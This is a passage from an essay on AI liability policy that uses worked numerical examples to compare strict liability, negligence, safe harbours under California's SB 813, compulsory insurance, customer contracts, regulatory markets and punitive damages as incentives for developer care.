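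Suppose a court judges care as accurately as the auditor does, so it finds 80% of careless developers negligent and 10% of careful ones. Each year, a careful developer then has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and being found negligent, while a careless one has a 0.8% chance.

| Rule | Damages needed to make care worthwhile | Average paid if careful | Most incentive from a $1 billion ceiling |
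|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5.6 billion | $5.6 million a year | $9.0 million a year |
| Negligence | $6.3 billion | $0.6 million a year | $7.9 million a year |

Careful developers fare much better under negligence than under strict liability, as Holmström's principle predicts, because negligence uses two signals: the catastrophe and a finding of carelessness. The two together are 80 times as likely from a careless developer as from a careful one. But careless developers sometimes escape liability, so the damages have to be a little higher. If the developer can pay only $1 billion, negligence gives even less incentive to be careful than strict liability does.

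A negligence rule also gives a developer no reason to take precautions whose absence a court would never notice. For example, staff might suspect that a model behaves strangely in long tasks but decide not to investigate. If their decision leaves no record, a court may well find that the company took reasonable care, whereas strict liability would still make the company pay for harm the model causes.

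Self-written frameworks can affect these cases too, because a court might treat a developer's breach of its own published plan as evidence of negligence. Breaking a promise would then cost far more than $1 million if a large accident followed, which would give developers another reason to promise little.

European law is closer to strict liability for some harms. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Care still matters indirectly, because a court has to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect.

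### Combining regulation with liability

Courts are unpredictable, especially when a technology is new and there is no agreed standard of reasonable care. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) show that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little under negligence liability alone, and that regulation before harm occurs can correct this. When the two are used together, the regulator should generally require less care than would be ideal, because the threat of liability also motivates companies to take care.

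Developers are likely to take too much care when a small extra precaution greatly reduces their chance of losing in court. Suppose a careful developer could spend $5 million a year on an extra safeguard that would reduce the yearly risk of a $20 billion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%. The safeguard would prevent only $2 million of expected harm a year. But if a court would find the developer negligent 30% of the time without the safeguard and never with it, buying it would save the developer $6 million a year in expected damages.

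Too little care is likely when careless companies often win. Suppose victims of a careless developer win only a fifth of the time because the standard of care is so vague, and a careful developer always wins. A careless developer then expects to pay

1% × 20% × $20 billion = $40 million a year,

which is less than the $50 million cost of care.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the first $20 million of that care, such as keeping records and hiring a monitoring team, which by itself reduces the risk only to 0.9%. If the developer stops there, it expects to pay $36 million a year in damages. Taking the remaining care would cost another $30 million, so the developer takes it. The partial requirement therefore leads to full care without the regulator having to specify the remaining $30 million of it.

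Combining requirements with liability works only if the developer can pay large damages. If it can pay only $1 billion, stopping at the required minimum of care costs it $1.8 million a year in expected damages. Liability then adds almost nothing, and the regulator would have to specify nearly all of the care. Laws that set modest requirements and leave the rest to the courts therefore work much better for harms that developers can pay for than for catastrophes.

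### Certificates as a defence

Some proposals would reward developers for good inputs by protecting them from liability, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. California's SB 813 began as such a proposal. The March 2025 version would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify models. A developer could then use the certificate as a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The organisation that sponsored the bill, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

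The Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity discourages careful planning and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. By May, certification gave developers only a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill did not become law that year, but Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom still planned to offer some liability protection in a later version.

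The law that the governor signed in September 2026 is far weaker and drops the original bargain. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an approved auditor. If a victim sues, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, fairly describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment.

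The objection to the original bargain is stronger when accidents are good evidence. Suppose a developer without a certificate would have to pay $1 billion for any catastrophe. A careless developer expects to pay $10 million a year and a careful one $1 million, so the incentive to take care is $9 million a year. A certificate that removes liability is worth ten times as much to the careless developer. If the certifier is as accurate as the auditor, the safe harbour reduces the incentive to $7.9 million. If victims must already prove negligence, and the court and the certifier make independent mistakes, the safe harbour reduces the incentive from $7.9 million to about $6.4 million.

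In general, a safe harbour strengthens the incentive to take care only if

*pass rate if careful* / *pass rate if careless* > *q* / *p*,

where *q* and *p* are the chances that a careless and a careful developer will have to pay without it. In the strict-liability example, *q*/*p* is 10, so a careful developer has to be more than ten times as likely to get the certificate. The auditor passes 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones, a ratio of only 4.5. If the auditor passed just 5% of careless developers, the ratio would be 18 and the incentive would rise to $9.4 million.

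Supporters of safe harbours could reply that these calculations leave out the main attraction, which is that protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to accept voluntary audits at no cost to the government. This works if the developer has a lot to lose. But with a $1 billion ceiling, a certificate is worth at most $10 million a year, and no developer would spend $50 million on care to get it.

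The wording California adopted is closer to the informativeness principle. A court can give a rigorous audit much more weight than a superficial one and still consider the accident. But developers can't know beforehand how much an audit will help, so the law gives them only a weak reason to commission one.

### Insurers and customers

Insurance can turn a rare, enormous penalty into a yearly bill. If a developer had to insure against $5.6 billion of damage, claims would average $5.6 million a year for a careful developer and $56 million for a careless one. An insurer that could tell the two apart and set premiums equal to average claims would charge the careless developer about $50 million more each year. A developer with only $1 billion to lose could pay such a premium, so compulsory insurance can provide incentives that liability alone cannot.

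If both developers pay the same premium regardless of care and the policy covers all the damage, insurance removes the $9 million incentive that a $1 billion ceiling provided. The insurer therefore has to inspect each developer's practices, using inputs to set the premium for covering an outcome.

Premiums reward care less when inspection is imperfect. Suppose the insurer uses the auditor's results and initially assumes that careful and careless developers are equally common. It then puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.9% after a failed audit and about 0.26% after a pass. A careless developer fails more often, so it pays a higher premium on average, but the difference is only about half what it would be with perfect information. The developer would need about $11 billion of cover, rather than $5.6 billion, before the premiums made care worthwhile.

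*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers have reduced harm in some industries and increased it in others. It argues that insurance has considerable potential to reduce harm from advanced AI, but that governments would probably have to intervene to realise it. One option it favours is compulsory cover for catastrophic rather than routine harm, from a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It opposes letting a developer rely only on an insurer that the developer owns, since that insurer would have little reason to be strict.

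Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

A similar pool could make AI developers monitor one another. If five developers each had to contribute up to $1 billion after a catastrophe, victims could collect up to $5 billion. The developer responsible would still lose only $1 billion, so its own incentive to be careful would remain $9 million a year. But its carelessness would also cost the other four a total of $36 million a year on average, so they would have good reason to pay for inspections and to insist on higher contributions from a developer that failed one. Competitors might use inspections to learn each other's secrets, so the inspector would have to be independent.

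Insurers may prefer not to cover AI risks. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If insurers exclude AI because they can't price the risk, a voluntary market will do little to discipline developers. If the law requires insurers to provide cover, they may charge even careful developers high premiums just because the risk is uncertain.

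Customers can also require inputs through their contracts. A bank could demand a record of every action an AI agent takes, notice of any security incident within a day, and the right to test each new version before using it. If the developer breaks these terms, the bank can end the contract without waiting for an accident or proving its losses. Outcome-based terms, which make the supplier pay for harm, are often weaker because software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay at the previous year's fees. A customer that paid $10 million that year could then recover at most $10 million from a developer whose model caused it $1 billion of damage.

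Large customers have the most influence, but they mainly protect themselves. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data, and may not care whether the same model helps someone attack a hospital. Governments could use their purchases to protect the public. Federal purchases could also weaken that protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

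### Markets for regulation

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a more ambitious private system in *Regulatory Markets*. A government would require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators it licensed. It would set the outcomes that had to be achieved, and the regulators would choose the inputs. One might rely on testing and another on continuous monitoring, and they would compete for customers. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

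This division of work is sensible because a legislature can say how many accidents it will tolerate but is poorly placed to decide how to test a new model. Private regulators could specialise, change their methods quickly and pay enough to attract engineers. Competition would also help keep their fees down. For frequent harms, such as misread X-rays, the government could compare different regulators' results to find out which methods work.

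Competition can also favour leniency, because companies choose who regulates them. The system works only if the government removes lax regulators, and they are hard to identify when harms are rare. The original SB 813 resembled a regulatory market in this respect, because certifiers would have had to reapply after three years and the attorney general could have revoked an approval if a certified model caused significant harm.

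Suppose a lax certifier oversees five careless developers, each with a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that they go three years without one is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. For a strict certifier with five careful developers, the chance is 98.5%. If the government judged certifiers only by catastrophes, it would renew most of the lax ones. To tell them apart, it would have to use other evidence, such as how often the models each certifier had approved took unauthorised actions in independent tests. The government would then need some of the technical expertise that the system was meant to let it do without.

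### The case for outcome-focused rules

This case looks stronger when compared with the input rules that governments have adopted. In the example, a $1 million fine for breaking a self-written framework gives a developer $700,000 of incentive to take care. Strict liability with a $1 billion ceiling gives it $9 million, about thirteen times as much. The developer also can't rewrite its duty to compensate the people it injures, as it can its framework.

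The $1 billion ceiling may also be too low for the leading developers. A company that could lose $50 billion in a judgment would have a $450 million incentive to prevent a catastrophe of that size, nine times the cost of care. Shareholders would bear most of that loss, and they can replace managers who take foolish risks. These companies may be able to pay for the harm from any one of many possible disasters.

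Liability also influences decisions that are difficult to write into any rule, such as whether to release a model, how many customers to give it to, and whether to follow up on a puzzling result. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to make these decisions well, and it can change its precautions as soon as it learns something new. A regulator would take months to discover a problem and longer to change the rules. The BetterBirth trial also counts against relying on procedures alone.

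The ceiling may be less of an obstacle if courts can act on smaller accidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI accident could easily have been a much larger disaster. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it caused.

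Suppose the same kind of failure causes ten $100 million accidents for every catastrophe. A careless developer then has about a 10% chance of a smaller accident each year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. A total payment of about $556 million per accident would therefore make the $50 million of care worthwhile. This payment is below the $1 billion ceiling and would consist of $100 million in compensation and $456 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be less than five times.

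This is a serious alternative to detailed input rules, though it would require changing the law, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. It would also work only if smaller accidents happen first and come from the same failures as the catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified, but a secret attempt to build a biological weapon might produce no smaller accident. To set the damages, a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, so it would need to know which safeguards the developer had in place and how well they worked.
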